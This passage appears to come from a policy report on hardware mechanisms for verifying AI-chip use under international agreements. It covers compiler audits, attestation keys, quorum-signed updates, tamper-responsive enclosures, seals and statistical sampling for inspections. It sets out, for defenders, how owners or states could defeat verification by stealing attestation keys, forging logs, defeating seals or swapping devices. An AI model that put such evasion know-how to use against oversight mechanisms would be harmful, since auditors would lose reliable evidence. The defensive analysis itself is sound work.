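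1. The auditor compiles A's source code with T. This gives a new compiler, X.
2. The auditor compiles A's source code again, this time with X. This gives Y.
3. The auditor compares Y with A, bit by bit.

X's machine code will differ from A's because T translates source code into different instructions. But X should behave as A's source specifies, and so should A if it hasn't been tampered with. In that case, X and A produce the same output from the same input. Compiling A's source with A produced A, and compiling it with X produced Y, so Y and A must be identical. If A contains the hidden behavior Thompson described, X lacks it, because it isn't in the source and T didn't add it. Y therefore lacks it too and doesn't match A.

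The test assumes that compilation is reproducible and that A was built with itself, or that the auditor can repeat the steps its makers used. It also assumes that T doesn't insert the same backdoor when it compiles A. T can otherwise be slow, old or even contain a different backdoor. Rival states could each run the test with a compiler they chose themselves, and an attacker would need to have infected both compilers to avoid detection.

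A match shows only that the compiler's binary corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read that source, and the large compilers in common use have millions of lines. A guarantee processor's developers could make the audit much easier by choosing a small compiler, though the firmware might run a little more slowly.

### Firmware that measures itself

Baker and colleagues see the same problem inside the device. The start-up code that calculates the first hash is part of what the auditor wants to check. Malicious start-up code can report the expected hash and then run different code, just as Thompson's compiler hid its own changes.

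Messages from the device can't rule this out, because the malicious code controls them. Inspectors have to read the start-up code directly from the silicon. It usually sits in read-only memory, so they can take apart a random sample of chips and scan that memory. Baker and colleagues recommend scanning only the first stage, which can be very small. Once inspectors have confirmed that this stage measures the next one correctly, each stage can verify the one after it. Baker and colleagues consider remote attestation fairly straightforward if the underlying hardware and firmware are secure, so most of the difficulty is in establishing that they are.

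### A key that must exist in only one place

Similarly, the signature is evidence about the device only if the attestation key exists solely inside an honest chip. Someone who stole a copy of the key could receive the auditor's random number, attach the hash of the approved firmware, sign both and pass every check in step 6. Pogorelec notes the same limit in OPAQUE's scheme, where a valid signature doesn't rule out that an attacker has already extracted the key.

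The reasoning is circular if the auditor relies on attestation alone. The signature is supposed to show that the device runs trustworthy firmware, but untrustworthy firmware could have leaked the signing key. The auditor also needs outside evidence of how the key was generated and where it has been kept since.

The simplest way to make a key is for the manufacturer to generate it and write it into the chip. But the manufacturer could keep a copy, or a thief could steal one, and the device would show no sign of it. A better way is for the chip to generate its own key and release only the public half. The manufacturer then never handles the private half, but can still work it out if it has rigged the chip's random number generator.

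A joint procedure can reduce this risk, using the same arithmetic as the Myst smart cards. For example, the device picks the secret 11 and reveals the matching public value. The auditor then contributes 6, and the device uses 17 as its key. Anyone who has the public values for 11 and 6 can check that the device's new public key is their sum. A manufacturer that predicted the 11 doesn't know the 6, and the auditor doesn't know the 11. As with Myst, the device reveals its public value first so that it can't choose its secret after seeing the other contribution. Rival states could each add a contribution, and the key would stay secret unless all of them cooperated with the manufacturer. They would have to enter their numbers over a connection that nobody else can record.

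This protects against a predictable generator but not against a chip that leaks the finished key. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the extra problems that arise when the auditor distrusts both the designer and the manufacturer, and they consider these problems potentially solvable. Reducing the remaining risk depends on checking the silicon and on the enclosure that keeps the owner away from the key.

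### Who keeps the list of genuine devices

Anyone can generate a key pair, so a public key can't be trusted until someone, normally the manufacturer, confirms that it belongs to a real guarantee processor. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia already supports a local table of keys for checking attestations on computers with no outside connection.

An auditor who distrusts the manufacturer has to consider both false and missing entries in its table of keys. A false entry could let a laptop pass as a genuine device, and a missing one could make an honest owner appear to be cheating. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring production publish its own table. This helps with both problems, because the tables would differ if the manufacturer added or removed a key.

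The parties need to agree on what to do when their tables differ. If an auditor accepts any key that appears in at least one table, one dishonest party can add fake devices, but if it accepts only keys that appear in every table, one dishonest party can disqualify a rival's real devices. The auditor could accept the keys in its own table automatically and treat the rest as unresolved until someone has inspected the devices.

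The tables are independent only if the monitors collect the keys themselves instead of copying the manufacturer's file. Each monitor should count the finished chips and read the public key from every one before the chip leaves the production line. If a factory produced 200 wafers with 400 working chips each, the table should contain 80,000 keys. If it contains 80,040, the 40 extra keys need an explanation. But this count can't detect a second copy of a genuine key, because both copies would share one entry.

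Some Intel processors have a similar commercial feature, a built-in identifier that lets customers check where the chip was made. Intel (2026) says these chips pass through a fixed set of sites in the United States, Ireland, Vietnam, Taiwan and Malaysia. The identifier is useful to a company that trusts Intel but wants to avoid chips from certain countries. It wouldn't satisfy an auditor who distrusts Intel, because Intel installs the identifier.

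The list also has to record which keys the parties no longer trust. An auditor working from last year's copy would accept a device whose key somebody reported stolen last month, so each copy needs a date and a signature, and the auditor should refuse copies older than a set limit.

### Who may sign updates

On most consumer devices, only the manufacturer can approve new firmware, using one private key. A designer with the same power over guarantee processors could sign an altered version for a favoured owner. The device would accept it because the signature was valid, even though the circuit, the original firmware and the attestation key were all sound. An auditor who checked the firmware measurement would see an unfamiliar hash, unless the altered firmware could also extract the attestation key and use it to sign a false report containing the original hash.

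A k-of-n rule spreads this power among several parties. As an illustration, suppose each party has a 0.1 chance of having its key stolen and a separate 0.1 chance of refusing to sign a needed update, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Stolen keys needed to forge an update | Refusals needed to block one | Chance of forgery | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (a single vendor) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
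| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring a simple majority of signers makes both forgery and blocking harder than relying on a single vendor. Beyond a majority, each extra required signature makes forgery harder but blocking easier. Blocking is also a security risk, since a party that wants to exploit a flaw it has found could refuse to approve the fix. A quorum is also slower than a single vendor, which matters when attackers already know about the flaw.

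Petrie and Aarne suggest setting different signature thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. They also recommend signature methods that could withstand attack by a quantum computer. Petrie and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from sole control of the rules by the owner to control by a quorum of states. Choosing the members is a political question, but the auditor's side should hold enough keys to block any update.

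The quorum helps only if the device checks signatures correctly. In March 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw called EntrySign in several generations of AMD processors. Intel, AMD's main rival, explains that the processors checked updates to their microcode (a processor's lowest-level instructions) with an unsuitable cryptographic function and shared a secret key. An attacker could therefore create updates that the processors would accept without any signature from AMD, so a rule requiring five signatures would not have helped.

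### Taking the power away from the designer

The designer may need sole signing power during development, but should lose it before the device reports to a distrustful auditor. Baker and colleagues say that such a device needs secure key revocation and note that this is already common in cryptographic systems.

Suppose version 7 of the firmware accepts updates signed by the designer alone, and version 8 accepts only updates signed by a quorum. The designer signs version 8, and the device installs it. If the owner can reinstall version 7, the designer can sign a malicious version 9, which version 7 will accept. The device therefore has to record permanently that version 8 is now the lowest version it may run. This rollback protection, which usually keeps out old bugs, also stops the designer from regaining sole control of updates.

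The auditor then has to confirm by attestation that each device has made the change, because a device that was in a warehouse during that period may still be running version 7. The start-up code may also contain the designer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. In that case, the chip must have a way to disable the key permanently, and inspectors should check for this feature before production begins.

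Some parties might want the opposite guarantee, that nobody can take a basic level of use away from them. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimal version of the rules that allows slower operation and that no update can revoke. But if someone finds a flaw in this version, nobody can repair it without the owners' cooperation, and an owner who wants to cheat could keep using the flawed version indefinitely.

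A device that only verifies can leave the timing of updates to its owner, because its attestation shows which version of the rules it used. The owner of an enforcing device can't be left to choose when to update. Periodic licences would force updates, but the device would have to detect when a licence had expired. Petrie and Aarne mention a secure clock or a counter of working cycles, but with a counter, the owner could leave chips idle and save their allowance for later. Short licences bring new rules into use sooner but are more work for the operator, although a one-way data link could deliver the licences automatically without letting any information out. Petrie and colleagues would make the licence interval adjustable, so that the parties could shorten it in a crisis.

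### Proving that nobody signed an update

To prove that a party signed an update, it is enough to produce the signature, even years later.

Proving that the party never signed a secret update is much harder. Signing takes a fraction of a second and leaves no trace in the public key or other signatures. A state could sign a secret update in a sealed room, deliver it by hand and install it on its own devices. Petrie and Aarne conclude that proving this never happened would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the party's private key.

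A counter could provide this evidence. Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips keep a tamper-resistant count of the certificates they sign, so that an owner can't hide one, and the same idea would work for the machines that sign updates. If a signing machine's counter shows 14 signatures and the public record contains 14 updates, the machine hasn't signed a secret one. But the auditor has to trust the counter and know that every copy of the key, including backups, is in a machine with a counter. This is the original problem of auditing a device in someone else's possession, but on a smaller scale, since there may be a dozen signing machines and a million guarantee processors.

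Public logs avoid much of this difficulty. Each guarantee processor installs an update only if it comes with proof that the update appears in a log anyone can read, so the parties can't use an update they signed in secret without publishing it. Web browsers use logs of this kind to expose falsely issued website certificates.

A device can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and continues until one hash remains, called the root. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the device recalculates the root. The proof needs three such hashes for a log with eight entries and 20 for a log with a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, which can travel with the update on a memory stick to a disconnected data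 centre.

The log's operator could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing the secret one only to certain devices. To prevent this, several independent witnesses sign each new root after confirming that the log has only grown since the last one, and devices accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. A secret update then requires help from the log's operator and several witnesses, as well as the quorum.

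People can learn from a log that an update exists, but they need the source code to judge whether it is safe. Outsiders can't review an update from its hash alone, so an entry that contains only a hash should raise an alarm. The parties should publish the source code with each entry and allow time for others to read and rebuild it before devices install the update. The protection also depends on every device refusing unlogged updates, which the auditor knows only from having checked the devices' firmware. A log therefore can't secure a device whose firmware was malicious from the start, but it does prevent malicious updates to trustworthy devices from going unnoticed.

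### The record of deployed systems

Confidential computing is the closest product in wide use. Processors with this feature run software in a protected area that even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read, and they use attestation to show remote customers what is running there. Its record is the best available evidence of how well attestation works in practice.

Researchers and manufacturers keep finding flaws in confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 such vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel reported that AMD had 1.8 times as many firmware vulnerabilities as Intel in confidential computing that year, and 4.4 times as many in the root of trust. If all of these figures come from the same data, Intel had about 15 of the 55 and AMD about 40.

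Intel says AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in confidential-computing firmware from 2023 through 2025, and seven times as many in root-of-trust firmware. It also says outside researchers found ten vulnerabilities in AMD processors released since the start of 2023 and one in Intel's. Intel published these comparisons to advertise against a competitor. Even if the counts are accurate, a company that searches harder or discloses more will report more flaws, so the ratios are a poor guide to which product is safer.

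Intel's claim to have found all of its own hardware vulnerabilities in 2024 may reflect a strong internal team, or it may mean that few outsiders looked. The experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said that hardware companies rarely hire leading academic laboratories to attack their products. Public rewards for finding even critical hardware flaws seldom exceed $100,000, far less than defeating a treaty's verification system would be worth to a state.

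Outsiders who look closely do find flaws. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a five-month review in 2025, by reviewers from Google and Intel, of TDX, Intel's system for protecting whole virtual machines. Intel patched five vulnerabilities afterwards. TDX is a useful comparison for an open guarantee processor because the source code of its central software module is public. Publishing the code allowed scrutiny, but it took a dedicated team to find these flaws in a product already protecting customers' data.

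Certification hasn't prevented failures either. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite the module's high security rating. They also list failures of secure boot at Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX. However, they cite evidence that breaking the secure boot of a fully updated iPhone has become much harder since the early 2010s. Apple controls the whole design and can update its phones quickly, but a guarantee processor run by rival states would largely lack these advantages.

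A manufacturer can repair most of these flaws, and many of them don't expose the attestation key. Intel acknowledges that in 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers showed that they could obtain attestation keys from confidential-computing processors. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (October 2025) extends the finding to newer server processors and repeats Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position, and that the researchers also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the CPU's protected virtual machines.

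Intel and AMD can reasonably leave physical attacks out of the threat model for a product sold to cloud customers, who mainly fear malicious software and dishonest remote administrators. An auditor can't do the same for a guarantee processor, because the owner has the device in its own building. Existing confidential computing may still suit a regulator who can rely on whistleblowers and surprise visits, but it provides weak evidence when the adversary is a state.

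### After a key is stolen

If a thief obtains one device's key and the auditor knows which one, the damage is limited. The parties revoke that key, and the auditor ignores later statements signed with it. Statements with earlier dates are also suspect, because the thief can backdate new ones. The auditor can safely keep only those that it received, or that appeared in a public log, before the earliest possible date of the theft.

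Usually the auditor wouldn't know which keys were stolen. If researchers publish a method for extracting keys from one model of guarantee processor, any owner of that model may have used it, and the forged statements would look the same as the genuine ones. Every statement from that model then loses its value as evidence, including those from owners who never tampered with their devices. An honest company could no longer prove that it had complied, or that its records were more reliable than a dishonest company's.

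A stolen key can also make the signed statements of secure devices false. In Petrie and Aarne's method for counting operations, each guarantee processor accepts logs from other genuine devices. A laptop with a stolen key could send a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, along with a log showing almost none. The secure devices would add this false log to their own and sign the total. Petrie and Aarne recognise a related danger in their scheme for encrypted traffic, where a compromised device holds the keys of the devices that send it data and could impersonate them. They suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its traffic with its private key, which would expose impersonation as long as the sender's private key is safe.

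Replacing the stolen keys takes more than a software update. If the flaw is in the firmware, the quorum can repair it and have each device generate a new key. But the auditor can't tell whether a request to register a new key, signed with the old one, comes from the device or from the thief. Somebody has to go to each device, confirm that it is the original, and read the new public key directly from it.

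If the flaw is in the silicon, the owners need new hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A guarantee processor on its own replaceable chip would cost far less to change than one built into the accelerator's die, though inspectors would still have to open every enclosure to swap it.

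## Seals, enclosures and random inspection of devices the owner holds

Between inspections, an owner may have months to alter the guarantee processor in its own laboratories, unobserved. Remote attestation can miss the change, because an owner who has extracted the device's attestation key can keep sending valid reports. The auditor therefore needs a barrier around the device that either records tampering or makes the device unusable when tampering starts. Inspectors then have to visit enough devices to find the records.

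### Resistance, evidence and response

A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, for example because its maker has set the circuit board in hard resin. Getting in takes time and equipment, but a skilled attacker who then repairs the damage may leave nothing for an inspector to notice. A tamper-evident device would still show traces of the entry, and a tamper-responsive one would already have reacted to it.

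Tamper evidence is useless unless someone inspects the device. Tamper response works with nobody present, but its sensors need a battery to keep working if someone unplugs the device.

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to disable an accelerator. Large capacitors could charge during normal operation and send a damaging voltage through the chip when the sensors detect a breach. This needs no change to the accelerator's die, so it suits existing hardware. A more experimental option is to coat the chip's surface with nanothermite, a material that burns very hot.

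Erasing the keys protects the owner's data and stops the device from signing anything else, but the auditor still has to find out that it happened. Each device could therefore send signed "all OK" messages at short intervals, and inspectors would investigate any device that stops sending them. The owner couldn't secretly return a breached device to service, because it can't sign the messages without its key.

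### Meshes and other sensors

Many responsive enclosures use a conductive mesh, a long thin conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit inside measures the conductor's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). A hole in the wall cuts or disturbs the conductor, which changes the reading. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, irregular supply voltages and unusual temperatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't stop the response by defeating a single part.

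An enclosure could also use radio to detect intrusion. A transmitter fills the enclosure with a weak signal, and anything that enters changes how the signal reflects. However, researchers had tested only metal probes on the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite, so its response to other materials is unknown.

Every sensor needs a threshold, and false alarms are expensive if the response destroys the accelerator. In a fleet of a million devices, one false alarm per thousand devices per year would ruin a thousand accelerators a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. A less sensitive setting would save that money but might let a careful intruder through. False alarms also give a cheating owner an excuse, because a device the owner ruined while trying to break in looks much like one that destroyed itself by mistake.

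### A key made from the enclosure

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns small accidental differences between manufactured objects into a secret number. Chips often use their own memory cells for this, but Petrie and Aarne propose using the enclosure.

Suppose a mesh has 257 segments, and the device records whether each segment after the first has a higher or lower capacitance than the one before it. Manufacturing variations too small to control determine the result of each comparison, so every enclosure gives a different string of 256 bits. The device computes its secret key from that string each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key while it is switched off. If someone makes a hole in the mesh, some of the bits change, and the device can no longer compute the right key to sign attestations or decrypt its data.

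This needs no battery, and the evidence lasts because the auditor can request a signature from the device at any time. But heat and age also change the readings slightly, so the device has to correct a few wrong bits. The more errors it can correct, the more damage an intruder can do without losing the key.

Petrie and Aarne describe other limits. Computing the key may take seconds, but stopping some attacks requires a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure may also need active sensors. The key also passes through ordinary circuits while the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Designers can reduce that risk by arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without destroying the PUF.

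The remaining limit is that enclosure PUFs suit devices that only report better than devices that also enforce rules. For verification, it is enough that a breached device can no longer sign. For enforcement, losing the PUF key stops an accelerator from working only if the key unlocks something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. A state could get around this by obtaining one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, and loading it onto all its devices.

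### Seals and cameras

Seals are the cheapest form of tamper evidence. An inspector fixes a seal across the joint of an enclosure, records its unique features and compares them with the record on the next visit. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals together with continuous camera surveillance, and Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt. Data centres usually have cameras already.

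Roger Johnston, a physicist who led seal-testing teams at the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories in the United States, found that many commercial and government seals could be defeated quickly and cheaply. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that can apparently be broken. Seals also depend on the inspector comparing them carefully, and someone who checks hundreds in a day may just glance at each one.

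An attacker who can defeat one seal without leaving a trace still has to do it thousands of times to free thousands of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre would be hard to hide, even with imperfect seals. Cameras help in the same way, since a recording of engineers opening rack after rack is suspicious even if it doesn't show what they did inside. But the recordings belong to the owner, so the auditor can't rely on them unless the cameras sign their footage with keys the owner can't reach. The auditor then has to protect the cameras too.

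### The top certification level

The main public benchmark for enclosures is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that handle encryption keys. At Level 4, the highest, a device must detect abnormal voltages and temperatures and erase its secrets on any attempted breach, according to *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor SecureW2. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated Level 4, sold by IBM and the New York company Private Machines.

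NIST, the American standards agency, publishes the certificates. *Certificate #4079* (2021) and *Certificate #4553* both cover IBM's 4769 encryption card, *Certificate #4558* (2023) covers the 4770, and *Certificate #3932* (2021) covers Private Machines' ENFORCER R1. If these are the four that Petrie and Aarne had in mind, they cover only three pieces of hardware.

All four belong to an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST scheduled all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list by 21 September 2026, and the entry for one of the IBM cards already shows the change. The move reflects the age of the standard and doesn't mean that anyone has broken the devices. Existing systems may keep using them, but a new project needs a certificate under the newer FIPS 140-3, and NIST warns that the choice may be limited for several years. Private Machines' successor device, the ENFORCER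 R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

A Level 4 rating is good evidence that a competent laboratory attacked a device in specified ways and failed, but it doesn't cover everything a state might try. The IBM certificates list "N/A" for mitigation of other attacks, meaning those outside the standard's main requirements. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how the current IBM and Private Machines devices would fare against a state. They know of no public break of these devices, but someone did break an older IBM model.

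The makers also publish little about their physical defences. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to attackers having the advantage in this field and designers relying partly on secrecy. An auditor from a rival state would have to trust the laboratory that did the testing under a US government programme. A designer could avoid some of this secrecy by publishing the type of mesh and the rules for reading it, while the accidental variations in each enclosure stay secret. An attacker would then have to learn those variations separately for each device. This would not help if the published design revealed a flaw that all the enclosures share.

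### AMD's tamper-resistant chips

An enclosure matters more if secrets are easy to extract from the chip inside. In 2026, AMD published two bulletins about its 7-series FPGAs, the kind of reconfigurable chip that a guarantee processor might use. In *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026), AMD acknowledged that an attacker could recover configuration data that was supposed to stay encrypted. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026) reported a similar finding by another researcher. Both attacks work through the back of the silicon and need physical access.

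AMD considers both attacks outside the threat model for these chips. In the September bulletin, it advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. The configuration of an open guarantee processor is public, so leaking it would do little harm. But an attacker who can read one kind of secret data inside a chip might also be able to read keys.

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced its tamper-resistant Versal TR chips, which combine ordinary processor cores with reconfigurable logic. According to the company's press release, carried in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the entire back of the main one. The chip won't start if anyone tampers with the protective die or removes it. AMD has also improved detection of power disturbances and added hardware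 for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, which Petrie and Aarne want in a guarantee processor.

These chips might make a good core for a guarantee processor, although AMD doesn't market them for that. The fastest can perform 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, nearly a fifth of the figure Petrie and Aarne give for an Nvidia H100. But AMD expects samples only in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028, too late for the large-scale deployment by 2027 that Petrie and Aarne hoped for.

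TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* points out that nobody outside AMD can test the protection until the samples arrive. AMD says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection applies only to specified methods of attack, but its public product page doesn't link to the document that lists them. The French institute CEA-Leti had already shown a shield for the back of a chip in 2017. TechRadar also cites researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who wrote in 2024 that such defences worked very well but were expensive and usually custom-made. A mass-produced part could lower the price. AMD's server processors get no such protection, and in September 2026 the company said it would not release mitigations for a newer physical attack on them.

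An auditor would also face two new difficulties. A protective die that keeps attackers from looking in through the back of the chip would presumably also block Huang's infrared inspection. Each Versal TR chip has a standard version with the same logic and the same footprint on the circuit board, which lets engineers develop a product before the protected chip is available. An owner could secretly fit the standard version instead, so inspectors would have to confirm which of the two is on the board.

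### Making an attack cost more than it gains

According to Petrie and Aarne, the public literature suggests that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states can probably do it. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems, and expect that states could get around device-based verification until there is substantial progress. An enclosure that can be defeated is still useful if an attack costs more than the attacker gains.

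Whether defeating the enclosures is worthwhile depends on how the attacker's costs grow with the number of devices. Suppose a state spends $50 million on learning to defeat one type of enclosure and then $20,000 on each device. Defeating the enclosures on 10,000 accelerators would cost $250 million, slightly less than the $300 million needed to buy 10,000 unmonitored accelerators at $30,000 each. If each device took $40,000 to defeat, the attack would cost $450 million, and the state would do better to look for unmonitored chips. If none were for sale, it would be worth the state's while to spend up to the value it places on the forbidden model, which could be far more than $450 million.

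A high cost per device doesn't deter an attacker who needs only one. In the same example, extracting a single attestation key costs $50.02 million, nearly all of it for research that the state may already have done for other reasons. With that key, the state could forge statements on a laptop.

For attacks on many devices, the cost per device is crucial, and Petrie and Aarne consider it difficult to estimate. The parties to an agreement could measure it by paying rival laboratories to defeat a batch of enclosures and report how long each took and how many accelerators they ruined. The losses matter because an attacker who ruins three devices in every ten has to attack about 1,430 to free 1,000, and then has to account for about 430 ruined ones.

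### Heat and repairs

The devices with Level 4 ratings store and use keys. An enclosure for an accelerator has to let out much more heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200.

The protective layer can go between the chip and its cooler if it is very thin and conducts heat well. Otherwise it has to surround the cooler too, and the heat needs a way through the layer. Air cooling requires openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside, and monitoring the foam's shape with radio sensors. With liquid cooling, pipes can cross the layer, or a closed loop inside can pass its heat to a second loop outside, which requires fewer openings but more parts.

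Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. On a $30,000 accelerator, that would limit the combined cost of the guarantee processor and enclosure to $300–600, $1,500 or $6,000, respectively.

Large clusters also break down often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model, more than eight a day. Not all of them came from faulty hardware, but a data centre can't run for months without anyone opening a server. Each repair is a legitimate reason to break the seals, and a cheating owner can use the repair as cover. If the key is derived from the enclosure, even an honest repair destroys it, and someone has to register the device again.

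Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer enclosures that nobody reopens. That works best for small ones. If each accelerator independently has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight of them has a 34% chance of at least one failure, and one with 72 has a 98% chance. Spares reduce the problem. An enclosure with eight accelerators that needs only seven has about a 6% chance of having fewer than seven working by the end of the year. Spares are easier to use in systems like Nvidia's NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grids that Google uses for its own chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

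An enclosure around a standard rack needs little adaptation to a particular accelerator, so designers could have it ready sooner than a smaller one. But an attacker who gets through it gains access to every accelerator inside, and its larger surface offers more places to look for a weakness. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip-sized enclosure inside a larger one might combine the benefits of both.

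### How many devices to inspect

Seals and enclosures show evidence of tampering only on the devices that somebody altered, and no auditor can closely examine a million devices. Auditors can examine a random sample instead.

Let f be the share of devices that are bad, and q the probability that an inspection of a bad device reveals the problem. A randomly chosen device then has a probability fq of being bad and caught, so one inspection finds nothing with probability 1 − fq. If the inspections are independent, n of them all find nothing with probability (1 − fq)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one bad device is therefore

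1 − (1 − fq)<sup>n</sup>

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fq), which is roughly 3/(fq).

| Share of bad devices | Every bad device recognised (q = 1) | Nine in ten recognised (q = 0.9) | Half recognised (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |

Finding a problem that affects 1% of devices takes 299 perfect inspections, whether the owner has 50,000 devices or 5 million. But a cheater usually needs to alter a certain number of devices, whatever the fleet's size. A thousand altered devices are 1% of a fleet of 100,000 and 0.1% of a fleet of a million, so the larger fleet needs ten times as many inspections.

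An owner with 1% of its devices altered would have only a 5% chance of passing an inspection of 299 randomly chosen devices, but a clean sample doesn't mean that the fleet is sound with 95% probability. A lower chance of detection might be enough to deter a covert adversary. If 1% of devices are altered, 69 perfect inspections have a 50% chance of finding at least one of them, and three annual rounds of 69 have an 87.5% chance if the alterations stay in place.

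The formula also assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent. If q is 0.9 because inspectors overlook one bad device in ten at random, a larger sample makes up for the errors. But q might also be 0.9 because there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner has a method of tampering that the inspectors can't detect. Then 299 inspections have about an 86% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of devices, and the auditor needs a different kind of inspection to raise that chance above 90%, however large the sample.

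Adding many cheap inspections to a few thorough ones can greatly improve an auditor's chance of finding a bad device. Suppose 0.1% of devices are bad and the auditor can afford to take apart only 100, with a 90% chance of recognising a bad one. The chance of finding at least one bad device is then about 9%. If the auditor also checks the seals on 3,000 other devices, with a 30% chance of recognising a bad one, the combined chance rises to about 63%.

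### Flaws from the factory

A hardware Trojan on the mask appears in every chip printed from it, so f is 1 in the formula and the sample can be tiny. If an inspection finds the Trojan half the time, independently for each chip, inspecting five chips gives a 97% chance of finding it. Inspecting more chips helps only against random errors, such as dirt on one image. It doesn't help if the Trojan consists of swapped cells that look identical under the microscope.

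A dishonest factory could try to make f smaller by using a second, altered set of masks for only some wafers. If it prints one of 200 wafers this way, 0.5% of the chips are bad, and a random sample would need 598 chips for a 95% chance of including a bad one. If observers have recorded which wafer each chip came from, they can instead take one chip from each of the 200 wafers and be certain of including a bad one.

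The mask for a small chip usually prints many copies of the design side by side, and a saboteur could alter only one of them. With 50 copies on the mask, 2% of the chips would be bad, and a random sample would need 149 chips to have a 95% chance of including a bad one. If the observers have also recorded each chip's position on the mask, they need only 50 chips, one from each position.

These sample sizes apply when an inspector examines each chip in full. If a laboratory saves time by grinding each chip down to a different layer, the sample must grow from 299 chips to 29,900 to detect a change visible in only one of 100 layers. When the guarantee processor is on the accelerator's own die, each chip costs $30,000, so the total rises from about $9 million to almost $900 million. Observers who keep good records at the factory can therefore save the auditor a great deal of money.

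### One device or thousands

An owner who alters devices after delivery can choose how many to alter, but a hidden training run requires many. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. If an owner has altered 5,000 of 100,000 devices, inspecting 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, assuming inspection always detects an alteration. If it has altered 5,000 of 4 million, the auditor needs 2,396 inspections for the same chance. A treaty organisation with a proper budget could manage either number.

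Stealing a model or an attestation key may take only one altered device. If a fleet of a million devices contains one altered device, inspectors who examine 299 devices have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, they would need to inspect 950,000. Sampling can't realistically solve this problem, so the auditor has to rely on the enclosure and on limiting what a stolen key can do.

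Inspections also have to happen often enough, because a hidden run that lasts three months may be over before an annual visit. If the enclosure keeps permanent traces of tampering, inspectors can still find the altered devices afterwards. Otherwise, they have to arrive while the alteration is in place, and an owner who knows the date can restore the original parts beforehand.

### Who draws the sample

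The owner can't choose which devices are inspected, because it would choose sound ones. If the auditor chooses, the owner may suspect the auditor of targeting the machines with the most valuable models. Both sides can trust a random draw that neither controls.

First, the two sides agree on a numbered list of every device and its location. Each side then picks a secret random number and publishes a hash of it, which fixes the choice without revealing it. Once both hashes are public, the sides reveal their numbers and add them. For example, if the list has 100,000 devices and the numbers are 73,412 and 58,903, the sum is 132,315. Dropping the leading 1 gives 32,315, so inspectors visit the device with that number. Software can derive the rest of the sample from the same sum. If at least one side chose its number at random, neither could have steered the result.

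The party that reveals second learns which devices were selected before the other party does, and could claim a technical fault to avoid an unfavorable selection. The rules should therefore treat a failure to reveal as a failed inspection. The list of devices must also be complete, because a device missing from it can never be selected.

The draw should happen as late as possible. If the owner learns on Monday that inspectors will examine device 32,315 on Friday, it has four days to replace the device with a sound one. Inspectors could instead arrive first, have the owner stop moving equipment, and only then complete the draw. Both sides have to agree on these access rules in advance.

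### Swapped and missing devices

Hardware designers also worry about substitution. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, reports that AMD's 2026 list of physical threats includes device substitution and swapped accelerator cards. If the owner can replace any sampled device with a sound one, q is zero no matter how many devices the inspectors examine.

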